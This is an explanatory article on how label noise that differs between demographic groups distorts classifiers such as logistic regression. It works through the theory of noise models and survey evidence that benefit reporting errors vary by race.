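# Unequal label-noise rates across demographic groups and the harm standard classifiers can do to minorities

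## How a classifier learns from recorded labels

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. It might sort loan applicants by whether they will repay, or patients by whether they are sick. Most classifiers come from supervised learning, in which a program fits the rule to past cases whose category, called the label, somebody has already recorded. Labels come from surveys, hospital files, police reports and paid annotators, and some of them are wrong. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites studies that put the share of incorrect labels in real-world datasets at roughly 5%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys a branch of learning theory that starts from the problem that training on partly incorrect labels makes a classifier worse.

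Recorded labels can be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, which skews American crime data against Black citizens, and patients who struggle to see a doctor go undiagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) collects such cases and concludes that models trained on these labels encode the bias and harm the disadvantaged groups. The noise rate is the probability that a recorded label differs from the truth. Label noise is group-dependent when this rate differs between demographic groups, which much of the literature calls label bias.

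Label noise often harms the group whose labels are wrong, but it can also harm a group whose labels are intact. In *Classification Under Misspecification*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) left the labels of one group, such as African Americans, intact and randomly flipped everyone else's at rates of up to 40%. Logistic regression, a standard learning method, then missed many of the high earners in the group with intact labels. A method built to tolerate uneven noise found noticeably more of them, although the two methods had nearly the same overall accuracy.

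### Features, true labels and recorded labels

That experiment used census answers, which also make a convenient running example. The *Adult* dataset (1996), hosted by the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine, contains 48,842 records with 14 features each, including age, education, occupation, marital status, race, sex and weekly hours of work. The task is to predict from these features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau, and counted more than three hundred papers on algorithmic fairness that had used them.

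Features are the facts given to the classifier. The true label is the fact it is meant to predict, here whether a person actually earns over $50,000. The recorded label is the entry in the dataset, which here comes from a survey. A respondent who forgets a second job, or prefers not to mention it, may have a true label of "high" and a recorded label of "low". Nothing in the file distinguishes that record from the others. The learning program has access to the features and the recorded label, but not the true label.

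### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest useful rule is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts "high" when the sum passes a threshold. For example, a rule might use two features, years of schooling and weekly hours, with invented weights of 0.25 and 0.05 and a threshold of 5.4. Someone with 16 years of schooling who works 45 hours scores 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, so the prediction is "high". Someone with 12 years and 40 hours scores 5, so it is "low". On a graph of schooling against hours, the people who score exactly 5.4 lie on a straight line, with the predicted high earners on one side and the predicted low earners on the other. Theorists therefore call such a rule a halfspace. Occupation isn't naturally a number, so analysts usually turn it into a series of yes-or-no features, each with its own weight.

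The whole population shares these weights. The weight on schooling is the one that best fits the file as a whole, even if a different weight would suit a minority better, and most of the file consists of people outside that minority. If race or sex is among the features, its weight can raise or lower the sum by a fixed amount for everyone in a group, but schooling and hours still count the same for them as for everyone else. Because the weights are shared, errors in one group's records can affect another group's predictions.

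### Logistic regression and the log loss

Logistic regression is a way of finding the weights, and it also turns the sum into a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out in two steps. The first adds a constant, the bias b, to the weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In the example b is −5.4, so that z is positive exactly when the sum passes the old threshold. The second step puts z through the sigmoid function,

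σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

an S-shaped curve that takes any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first person above has z = 0.85 and a score of 0.70; the second has z = −0.4 and a score of 0.40. The usual decision is "high" for a score above 0.5. Since σ(z) is above 0.5 exactly when z is above 0, the rule is still a linear classifier.

To choose the weights, the learner needs a measure of how badly a given set of them fits the records. Logistic regression uses the log loss, also called cross-entropy. Write y = 1 for a recorded label of "high", y = 0 for "low", and p for the score. The loss on one record is

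−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the file. For the person with a score of 0.70 the loss is 0.36 if the recorded label is "high" and 1.2 if it is "low". It climbs steeply for confident misses. A score of 0.95 against a recorded "low" costs 3.0, and as the score approaches 1 the cost grows without limit.

Training means finding the weights with the lowest average loss over all the records. The standard procedure, gradient descent, starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly changes them in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single record, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on feature x is (p − y)x. Each record therefore affects a weight in proportion to both the gap between the score and the recorded label and the size of the feature.

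Jurafsky and Martin take y to be the correct label, but the formula works the same way when it isn't. Suppose the classifier gives a true high earner a score of 0.95. If the recorded label is correct, the gap between score and label is 0.05, and this person hardly moves the weights. If the person is wrongly recorded as a low earner, the gap is 0.95, nineteen times as large, and the weights move in the opposite direction. So the wrong records that move the weights most are often those of people the classifier had scored correctly.

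### Why learners do not minimise the count of mistakes

Somebody who uses a classifier presumably cares about how many mistakes it makes, not about its average log loss. But the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, partly because it has no useful slope. A tiny change in a weight usually changes nobody's prediction, so the count stays flat and does not show which way to adjust the weight, until some person crosses the threshold and the count jumps. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, recall that finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every large dataset, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

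Learners minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex penalty that stands in for the number of mistakes. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a low point that is not the lowest. Examples are the log loss and the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. When the family of rules is rich enough to contain the best possible classifier, minimising a reasonable surrogate also minimises mistakes, given enough data. Linear rules are a narrow family, though, and when a family does not contain the best possible classifier, the rule that minimises the surrogate can make many more mistakes than the best rule in the family.

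Ben-David and colleagues give an example with a single feature, illustrated here with specific numbers. Of 1,000 people, 450 have a feature value of +0.01 and the label "high", and 450 have a value of −0.01 and the label "low". The remaining 100 are far from zero and reverse the pattern, with 50 at −1 labelled "high" and 50 at +1 labelled "low". The sensible rule predicts "high" for values above zero and makes 100 mistakes. Logistic regression that starts with a weight of zero gives everyone a score of 0.5, so every gap between score and label is one half. The 900 people near zero pull the weight towards the sensible rule with a total force of 900 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 4.5, while the 100 far from zero pull it the other way with a force of 100 × 0.5 × 1 = 50. The weight becomes negative and stays negative, and the rule with the lowest log loss makes 900 mistakes.

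This dataset was built as a worst case, and no real dataset looks like it. But it shows that a record's influence on a surrogate loss depends on its position as well as its label, so a minority of records in the right positions can outweigh the rest.

### Accuracy, missed positives and calibration

Judging the finished classifier requires measures other than the loss. As an invented example, suppose it gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and the true labels of 900 people from a majority and 90 from a minority are available for checking.

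| Group | Score | Prediction | True high earners | True low earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.8 | high | 144 | 36 |
| Majority | 0.1 | low | 72 | 648 |
| Minority | 0.8 | high | 8 | 2 |
| Minority | 0.1 | low | 8 | 72 |

Accuracy is the share of people whose prediction matches their true label. It is slightly higher in the minority (80 out of 90, or 89%) than in the majority (792 out of 900, or 88%).

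The false negative rate here is the share of actual high earners whom the classifier predicts to be low earners. The classifier misses 72 of the 216 high earners in the majority (a third) and 8 of the 16 in the minority (half). If a "high" prediction helps someone get a loan, a creditworthy member of the minority has a noticeably worse chance of getting one.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) turned this concern into a criterion called equality of opportunity, which requires the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) to be the same in every group. The classifier in the table fails because its true positive rate is two thirds in one group and one half in the other. They also define a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which additionally requires that true low earners have the same chance of being wrongly classified as "high"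 in every group.

A score is calibrated for a group if, among the members who get a score of 0.8, 80% really are positive, and likewise for every other value. The scores in the table are calibrated for both groups. At a score of 0.8, 144 of 180 members of one group and 8 of 10 members of the other are positive, and at 0.1, 72 of 720 and 8 of 80 are. A slightly weaker criterion, group sufficiency, requires only that people with the same score have the same probability of being really positive in every group. Halving all the scores in the table would break calibration but not sufficiency.

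So a classifier can be perfectly calibrated for a minority and still miss half of the minority's high earners. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, point out that even a score that gives everyone their group's average is calibrated. In the table, that score would be 0.24 for each member of the majority and about 0.18 for each member of the minority, so a cut-off of 0.5 would identify no high earners in either group.

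Calibration matters here mainly because ordinary training tends to produce it without any special constraint. Liu and colleagues proved that the calibration gap, the average distance between the score and the rate of positives within groups, is small whenever the learned score's loss is close to that of the best possible score, which may use group membership as well as the features. Their bound is looser for small groups, and for a group with 1% of the population it is ten times what it would be for the population as a whole. "Positive" in the theorem means positive according to the labels that define the loss, so a classifier trained on recorded labels learns scores that fit those labels, which may be wrong.

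Accuracy is the measure people quote most readily, but it is nearly useless for judging how well a classifier works for a small group. If 100 out of 10,000 people belong to a group, a classifier that misclassifies all 100 of them and nobody else is still 99% accurate.

The Adult dataset is close to this case. Chen and colleagues report that 23.9% of the people in it have high incomes and 9.6% are African American, but only 1.2% are both. A classifier could miss all of these African American high earners and lose at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

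Computing accuracy separately for each group doesn't help much either. The $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women, so a guess of "low" is usually right for either group. Ding and colleagues found that a standard logistic regression on Adult reaches 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% on the Black records and 92.7% on the female ones. These higher accuracies don't show that the classifier serves either group unusually well, because a rule that predicted "low" for every African American in the data would already be right about 87% of the time.

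All of these measures refer to the true label, but an analyst usually has only the recorded label for both training and testing. A model's score against noisy labels can therefore overstate its accuracy considerably. The analyst can compute the false negative rate only over people recorded as high earners, so it leaves out any high earner whose recorded label is "low", whatever the classifier predicts for them.

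## Kinds of label noise and what each does to the best possible decision

Whether wrong labels do lasting damage depends on which labels are wrong, as well as how many. If 40% of all labels are flipped at random, a good enough learner with enough data can still find the best possible decision rule. But if half of the true high earners are labeled as low earners and every other label is right, the same learner will predict "low" for almost everyone, even though only about 12% of the labels in the Adult data would be wrong.

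Theorists describe such differences with noise models, which are assumptions about what can affect the chance of a wrong label. Five are relevant here.

| Noise model | What the chance of a wrong label may depend on | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | one rate r, below 1/2 |
| Class-dependent | the true label | two rates a and b, with a + b < 1 |
| Group-dependent | the true label and the group | a pair a and b for each group, with a + b < 1 |
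| Massart | all the features, in any way | no rate above a fixed bound below 1/2 |
| Fully adversarial | anything at all | only the total share of wrong labels |

### Uniform, class-dependent and group-dependent noise

The simplest model is uniform random noise, in which every label flips independently with the same probability r, regardless of the person or the true label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues credit it to Angluin and Laird (1988) in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. A clerk who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes roughly this kind of error. The model requires r to be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the recorded labels would carry no information about the true ones.

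Class-dependent noise has two rates, where a is the share of true positives recorded as negative and b is the share of true negatives recorded as positive. If survey respondents sometimes leave out a second job but never invent one, a is above zero and b is zero. One rate may exceed one half, as with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, but their sum must stay below 1. At a + b = 1, true positives and true negatives are equally likely to be recorded as positive, so the label carries no information.

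Group-dependent noise gives each group its own pair of rates, as in the model that Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, set out. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, write each group's rates as a transition matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each recorded label:

| | Recorded "high" | Recorded "low" |
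|---|---|---|
| True "high" | 1 − a | a |
| True "low" | b | 1 − b |

Each row adds up to 1. If 30% of a group's high earners are recorded as low and none of its low earners are recorded as high, its rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 1). Zhang and colleagues call a dataset label biased if at least one group's matrix differs from the population's average matrix. Under that definition, a dataset is biased even if the noise within each group is symmetric, meaning high and low labels are flipped at the same rate, as long as that rate differs between groups, say 10% in one and 20% in another.

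The matrix depends on the strong assumption that, among people with the same group and the same true label, errors are unrelated to the other features. Wang and colleagues give the example of a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. Under this assumption, a woman with textbook symptoms is as likely to go undiagnosed as a woman with unusual ones. The assumption is hard to believe of most diseases, but it reduces the unknowns about the errors to two numbers per group.

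### Massart noise and adversaries

Massart noise drops this assumption. Each combination of features can have its own noise rate, anywhere from zero up to a fixed bound below one half, and the learner does not know these rates. The name comes from a 2006 paper by Massart and Nédélec, but Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*, trace very similar definitions to Sloan and Rivest in the 1980s and a related one to Vapnik before them. The 2021 paper uses handwriting as an example, since a reader is much more likely to mistake a cursive "e" for an "a" than to misread a capital letter.

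Group-dependent noise is a special case of Massart noise if it is symmetric within each group, every rate is below one half and the features include the group. For example, if the rate is 0.05 in a minority and 0.4 in the majority, a person's features determine the rate, and no rate exceeds 0.4. An algorithm that works under Massart noise with a bound of 0.4 therefore works here too, and it doesn't require information about which group has the noisier labels.

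Chen and colleagues, like most theorists who work on Massart noise, treat the true label as a fixed function of the features, which fits census data badly. Two people with the same age, schooling and occupation can have different incomes, and if 60% of such people are high earners, the best guess is wrong for 40% of them even with perfect records. This uncertainty has to count as noise, which pushes the bound on the noise rate towards one half. Diakonikolas and colleagues allow the bound to equal one half, and note that the only remaining assumption is then that the best possible classifier has the chosen form, such as a halfspace.

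Massart noise can also be described in terms of an adversary who wants to spoil the classifier, an idea that Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, credit to Sloan. The adversary gets to label each record with a probability equal to the noise bound, say 0.2. The adversary may write the true label or a false one, and may treat different people differently. Always lying about one kind of person gives a noise rate of 0.2 for them, and lying half the time about another kind gives a rate of 0.1. Every pattern of rates up to 0.2 corresponds to some such policy, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Chen and colleagues suggest a realistic version, in which an agency assigns labelling work at random and some of the annotators are prejudiced.

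In a fully adversarial, or agnostic, model, the adversary can also choose which records to falsify. This makes a large difference for a minority. African American high earners make up 1.2% of the Adult data, or nearly 600 people. An adversary who can change any 2% of the labels could relabel all of them as low earners. Under Massart noise with a bound of 2%, the adversary could on average change the labels of about 12 of them.

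Chen and colleagues cite a result by Daniely that learning halfspaces under fully adversarial noise, the worst case, is computationally hard even if the aim is only to do slightly better than guessing. Massart noise is a compromise that is more realistic than a single noise rate for everyone and still allows efficient algorithms with guarantees.

### Faults that are not label noise

Label noise is easy to confuse with noise in the features, such as an exam score that measures a student's knowledge imperfectly, which can also produce gaps between groups. Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that feature noise can hurt one group more than another even when everyone's features are equally noisy, the data are unlimited and the values to be predicted are correct. In linear regression, noisy features flatten the fitted line and pull predictions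 towards the population average, so the model underestimates a group whose true average is well above it. Random errors in the values to be predicted would leave the line unchanged if they averaged out to zero. Khani and Liang found that adding feature noise widened the gap between groups in data on school grades and on crime rates, but not in data on law students, where the groups had similar averages and spreads.

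Recorded group membership can also be wrong. If a person's race is wrong but their income, the label, is right, the label is not noisy, though any comparison between the groups will be inaccurate.

People can also be missing from the data altogether. Chen and colleagues support the idea that noise differs between groups partly by citing studies of survey non-response and the recruitment of minority participants. Those studies are weak evidence about wrong labels, because they concern people who were never in the data, and a group can be badly underrepresented even when all its labels are correct.

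### Symmetric noise leaves the best decision alone

To separate the damage caused by label noise from the damage caused by a particular learner, we can imagine a learner with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to find the exact probability of a positive recorded label for every combination of features.

Write q for the true probability, meaning the share of people with given features who really are positive. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes, known as the Bayes classifier, predicts "positive" when q is above 1/2. The unlimited learner has only the recorded labels, so it applies the same cut-off to the recorded probability. Among people with the same features, a share 1 − a of the true positives keep a positive label and a share b of the true negatives acquire one, which gives

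recorded probability = (1 − a)q + b(1 − q).

If the noise is symmetric, a and b both equal r, and the formula rearranges to

recorded probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2r)(q − 1/2).

For every r below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so the recorded probability is on the same side of 1/2 as the true one. Noise at r = 0.4 moves a true probability of 0.7 to 0.54 and one of 0.3 to 0.46, and neither decision changes. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that this also holds when r varies from person to person with the features. Rates of 0.05 in one group and 0.4 in another therefore change nobody's best decision, provided that the features include the group. The limit on the noise rate is higher with more than two categories. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), it is (K − 1)/K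 for K categories, or 90% wrong labels for ten categories.

Symmetric noise still makes it harder to learn from finite data. A recorded probability of 0.54 is much harder to tell from 0.5 than one of 0.7. Reaching the same confidence takes about thirty times as many records, and a small group with noisy labels may not have that many. Menon and colleagues also show that a learner's excess mistakes on the true labels, compared with the best possible rule, are at most 1/(1 − 2r) times its excess mistakes on the recorded labels, where r is the highest noise rate anywhere. At r = 0.4 the factor is 5.

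The result also holds only for a cut-off of 1/2. A bank might lend only to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.8. In a group with r = 0.4, even somebody certain to repay has a recorded probability of 0.6, so a bank that applied its cut-off to the recorded probabilities would refuse the whole group. The correct cut-off for that group would be 0.56, but the bank can't work that out without knowing r. With a low cut-off, the whole group can be accepted instead. A clinic that follows up everyone whose recorded probability of disease is above 0.2 would follow up every member of a group with r = 0.4, since even a healthy member has a recorded probability of at least 0.4.

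The group does have to be among the features. Take 100 people whose recorded features are identical, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, where the true probability of being a high earner is 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. There are 40 + 15 = 55 high earners among them, so the best single guess is "high". Now let A's labels flip at a rate of 0.4 while B's stay correct. Of A's labels, 28 say "high" (24 correctly and 4 wrongly), and B's 15 bring the total to 43 out of 100, so the unlimited learner guesses "low". The noise flips both labels at the same rate, but it lowers the share of "high" labels in A from 0.8 to 0.56. An analyst who removes race from the features as a precaution can therefore make harmless noise harmful.

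When the classifier can see the group and uses a cut-off of 1/2, symmetric noise can do harm only through the learner, either because it has too little data or because its model or loss is too rigid. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives an example in which 10% of cases are positive and 30% of labels flip uniformly. The best rule is a straight line that misclassifies 7.0% of cases. As the training data grew, the error rates of a nearest-neighbour method and a support vector machine approached 7.0%, but the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each recorded class, did not. Its standard formula implies that, even with unlimited data, it would find only about 16% of the true positives, compared with 46% for the best rule, while its error rate would rise only to about 8.6%.

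### Under-recorded positives move the cut-off

Under class-dependent noise the unlimited learner itself goes wrong. Setting the recorded probability equal to 1/2 and solving for q gives the true probability at which its decision changes, a formula that Natarajan and colleagues derived:

cut-off = (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

In a group where 30% of the positives go unrecorded and no negative is recorded as positive, a = 0.3 and b = 0, so the cut-off is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Everyone with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.71 should get a positive prediction but gets a negative one. If 1,000 members of the group have a true probability of 0.6, then 600 of them are high earners, but only 420 are recorded as such. The learner predicts "low" for all 1,000 and misses all 600. Judged by the recorded labels, "low" is the better prediction, because it matches 580 of them and "high" would match only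 420.

At a = 0.5 and b = 0, the cut-off is 1. Even people certain to have high earnings are recorded as high earners with probability 0.5, which isn't above one half, so the learner predicts that nobody is positive.

| True probability | Recorded, r = 0.4 | Recorded, a = 0.3, b = 0 | Recorded, a = 0.5, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
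| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Only the under-recording in the third column changes decisions, even though the symmetric noise in the second produces far more wrong labels, at least when positives are a minority.

If the noise rates differ between groups, the cut-offs differ too. Suppose that a is 0.3 in a minority and zero in the majority, and that the features include the group. Two people with the same true probability of 0.6, one from each group, then get opposite predictions. Nothing in the learning algorithm favors either group, and the difference in predictions comes from the labels.

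False positives lower the cut-off. With a = 0 and b = 0.3, as might happen where police wrongly record innocent people as offenders, it falls to about 0.29. Wang and colleagues construct a case with b = 0.7, where the cut-off is below zero and the learner predicts "positive" for the entire group. The errors can also spread to a group with correct labels. In the same example, 25 true negatives from such a group have the same features as 100 true negatives from the noisy group, 70 of whom are labelled positive. The pooled data therefore contain 70 positive and 55 negative labels for these features. If group membership is not among the features, the unlimited learner predicts "positive" for all 125 people.

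These results all follow from a general rule, for which *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a proof: the best classifier is the same for recorded and true labels exactly when the noise leaves the more probable label more probable for every combination of features. Cannings and colleagues expressed the condition in terms of the two rates. When q is not exactly 1/2 and a + b is below 1, the decision survives if

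(a − b) / [(2q − 1)(1 − a − b)] < 1.

With symmetric noise the left side is zero, so the condition always holds. Otherwise the gap between a and b matters most where q is close to 1/2. If the features determined the true label, so that q was always 0 or 1, class-dependent noise would not harm the unlimited learner as long as both rates were below one half. The noise harms people whose features leave the true label uncertain, and there are many of them when the label is something like income.

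More data of the same kind cannot make up for not knowing the noise rates. A recorded probability of 0.42 could mean a true probability of 0.42 and perfect records, or a true probability of 0.6 and records that miss 30% of positives. The right prediction is "low" in the first case and "high" in the second, but the recorded data are the same in both. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most problems with unknown noise rates, the recorded labels do not determine the best rule.

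*Label Noise* (2024) concludes that training as though the labels were clean comes close to the best worst-case guarantee any method can offer. This is compatible with the previous, less optimistic result. Without information about the noise, a method can hardly do better than ignore it, but the outcome may still be bad for a group with many unrecorded positives. Improving that outcome requires information from outside the dataset, such as an audit that compares some of the group's recorded labels with the truth.

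## Survey evidence that reporting errors differ between groups, and the role of trust

Wrong labels are easiest to identify when they can be checked against independent records. American household surveys collect data on benefits and wages, and the government keeps its own records of both. Comparisons show that benefits are missing from the survey data more often for Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents than for white respondents. The pattern for earnings is less consistent, though women tend to report theirs more accurately than men do. Researchers know much less about why the groups differ. Distrust of institutions is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet separated its effect from those of other causes.

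### The reasons that Chen and colleagues give

The label noise in the Adult experiment was artificial, so its relevance depends on whether real noise also varies between groups. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to think it does. They suggest that in microcredit (small loans to people whom ordinary banks tend to turn away), some groups may trust the system less and therefore report less accurately about themselves. This would be label noise if the answers serve as labels. For this claim they cite a history of credit cooperatives in Ireland before the First World War, a study of rural cooperative banks in Italy, and a review of research on savings among the poor. These works may well discuss trust, but they are unlikely to contain checks of borrowers' answers against the truth.

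The cited studies on minorities in sample surveys concern people missing from the data rather than people who give wrong answers.

Their last reason comes from Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), who model people paying to change the features a classifier sees, when the same change costs some groups more than others. For example, a rich family can more easily hire a tutor to raise a child's test score than a poor one can. The score is a feature, not a label, so this isn't itself label noise, but it can look similar in the data. If many applicants paid to reach a high score, more of the people with that score will be negatives than one would otherwise expect. A model of this kind can be used to predict the effects of unequal costs, but not to measure how unequal they are.

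So the assumption that noise rates differ between groups may be right, even though the cited works do little to support it. Much better evidence comes from economists who study survey accuracy.

### Benefits that respondents leave out

Meyer, Mittag and Wu (2024), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Measurement Error*, reviewed eighteen studies that compare survey answers with government records, person by person. Nearly all use one of three large US Census Bureau surveys: the American Community Survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, and the Current Population Survey, which is also the source of the Adult data. The government records cover benefits such as food stamps, unemployment insurance and Social Security (the public pension and disability scheme).

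The Census Bureau links survey records to benefit records by looking up the name, address, sex and date of birth from each record in a reference file of Social Security numbers. If it finds a match, it attaches a scrambled version of the number to the record. Two records with the same scrambled number should belong to the same person. In recent years the Bureau has found a number for more than 90% of survey respondents. The studies treat the benefit record as correct, which is reasonable because an agency usually knows whom it has paid.

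Each comparison gives the share a of true recipients who appear in the survey as non-recipients and the share b of true non-recipients who appear as recipients. These are the error rates of class-dependent noise when "received the benefit" is the positive label. The table gives selected values of a, in percent.

| Benefit and survey | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, Current Population Survey, 2011 | 33.2 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 43.3 |
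| Unemployment insurance, Survey of Income and Program Participation, 2010 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 45.7 |
| Social Security, Current Population Survey, 2013 | 6.4 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Food stamps, Survey of Income and Program Participation, 2010–13 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 20.0 | – |
| Food stamps, Survey of Income and Program Participation, 2014–20 | 24.5 | 25.1 | – | – |
| Medicaid, Current Population Survey, 2002 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 47.1 |
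| Private pensions, American Community Survey, 2013 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

Social Security has the largest relative gap. The survey misses 6.4% of white recipients and more than twice that share in each of the other groups. These figures come from a single study of people aged 65 and over.

The gaps between groups are widest in absolute terms for unemployment insurance, where the Current Population Survey misses a third of white recipients and about half of Black and Hispanic recipients.

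Survey labels are not always noisier for minorities. Surveys miss Black and white recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, at practically the same rate, and the same is true of food stamp recipients in the more recent data. In the American Community Survey, Black pensioners are slightly less likely than white ones to leave out a private pension.

False claims of receipt are usually rare, but they also vary by race. These are the values of b from the same surveys, in percent.

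| Benefit and year | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, 2011 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unemployment insurance, 2010 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Social Security, 2013 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 39.6 | 34.5 |
| Food stamps, 2010–13 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 4.9 | – |
| Food stamps, 2014–20 | 0.4 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Medicaid, 2002 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Private pensions, 2013 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 7.4 | 6.2 |

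The high values for Social Security involve few people, because most Americans aged 65 and over receive it. Black non-recipients have a higher b than white ones for every benefit that Meyer and colleagues could compare, and in four of the nine comparisons their rate is more than double the white rate. Hispanic and Asian respondents have a higher b than white respondents in only about half of the comparisons.

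Differences in age, income or schooling between the groups could explain part of these gaps, so several of the studies compare minority respondents with otherwise similar white respondents. In the Current Population Survey, this adjustment reduces the extra risk that a recipient of unemployment insurance does not report it from about 16 to 9 percentage points for Black respondents and from about 18 to 12 for Hispanic respondents. For Asian respondents, the extra risk stays at about 10 or 11 points. For food stamps, the adjusted Black–white difference is mostly between 7 and 11 points.

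The adjusted differences are large compared with those for other characteristics. In one study of New York households, the Black–white difference in missed benefits was up to almost four times the difference between households at the poverty line and households with twice that income.

The age, income and schooling data used in these adjustments come from the same surveys and can also be wrong. Errors in the matching could distort the comparison as well. Meyer and colleagues expect wrong matches to make b look too high and a look too low, so worse matching for minorities would hide part of the gap in missed benefits but could exaggerate the gap in false claims.

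### What these errors would do to a classifier

Even when few labels are wrong overall, the error rate among recipients can be very high, as in the unemployment insurance figures. Of 1,000 Black adults, about 83 received the benefit according to the government's records. With a (the share of recipients who don't report the benefit) at 49% and b (the share of non-recipients who report it) at 0.8%, the survey records about 42 of the 83 as recipients, along with about 7 people who received nothing. Fewer than 5% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but about half of the recipients are mislabelled. Of 1,000 white adults, about 59 received the benefit. The survey records 39 of them as recipients, along with 3 people who received nothing, so just over 2% of the labels are wrong.

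Errors like these can reverse a comparison between groups. According to the survey, 3.4% of Hispanic adults and 4.2% of white adults received unemployment insurance, but in the government's records, the shares were 6.2% and 5.9%. An analyst with only the survey might conclude that Hispanic workers have trouble getting the benefit, when they receive it slightly more often than white workers.

The cut-off formula for class-dependent noise shows how the same rates would affect a classifier. Suppose a very flexible classifier is trained on the 2011 answers to predict who receives unemployment insurance, with group among the features, and that the errors within each group are unrelated to the other features. The classifier would predict "recipient" for a white person whose true probability of receiving the benefit is above 0.75, but for a Black person only if that probability is above 0.98. For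 Hispanic people the cut-off is 1.03, so the classifier would never predict that any of them receives the benefit.

The 2010 figures from the other survey give cut-offs of 0.75 for white people, 0.86 for Hispanic people and 1.00 for Black people. White respondents have the advantage in both surveys, but the order of the Hispanic and Black groups changes. Correcting for the noise would require error rates from the same survey as the data, since even a closely related survey can have quite different rates.

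The direction of the noise also depends on the label. When a respondent leaves out unemployment insurance, a label for receiving it becomes falsely negative, but a label for being poor can become falsely positive because the household looks poorer than it is. Meyer and colleagues report a study that corrected many sources of income in the 2017 Current Population Survey at once. The poverty rate fell from 14.7% to 7.5% among Black Americans and from 6.4% to 3.9% among white Americans. The corrected rate was therefore about 51% of the survey rate for Black Americans and about 61% for white Americans. A classifier trained on the uncorrected label would tend to overpredict poverty, and more so for Black people. In one study of older Americans, however, the proportional fall in poverty was slightly larger for white people than for Black people.

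### Earnings are harder to check

Meyer and colleagues leave earnings out of their review because they know of no good measure of true earnings. Tax and payroll records omit cash wages, so when a survey answer is higher than the official figure, the survey answer may be more accurate. Other economists have used the official figures anyway, with varying degrees of caution.

The best-known comparison by sex is Bound and Krueger's *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (1989), which matched survey answers about earnings in 1976 and 1977 with the payroll records that employers had sent to Social Security. The main sample had 2,924 men and 465 women, all heads of households. Bound and Krueger estimated that real differences between people accounted for 82% of the variation in reported earnings among men and 92% among women, with the rest due to error. The variance of the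 errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, was more than twice as large for men as for women.

A second measure in the same paper, the average change in true earnings that goes with a given change in reported earnings, is slightly higher for men than for women in 1977 (0.97 against 0.93). Men score well because their errors lean towards the average. Those with high earnings tend to understate them, which narrows the range of the reports and offsets some of the random error. This matters to an economist estimating an average relationship. It is less relevant to a classifier, because errors that offset each other in a regression still leave individual men on the wrong side of a threshold.

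The women in that sample were much more likely than the men to have answered the survey themselves instead of having a relative answer for them. That doesn't seem to explain the women's greater accuracy, because men who answered for themselves were only a little more accurate than men in general.

*The Good, The Bad and The Ugly* (Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak, 2025) compared earnings reported in the Current Population Survey from 1996 to 2019 with tax records, and also found that women's errors were typically smaller than men's. A group that is disadvantaged in the labour market, or has fewer people above an income threshold, does not necessarily have noisier labels.

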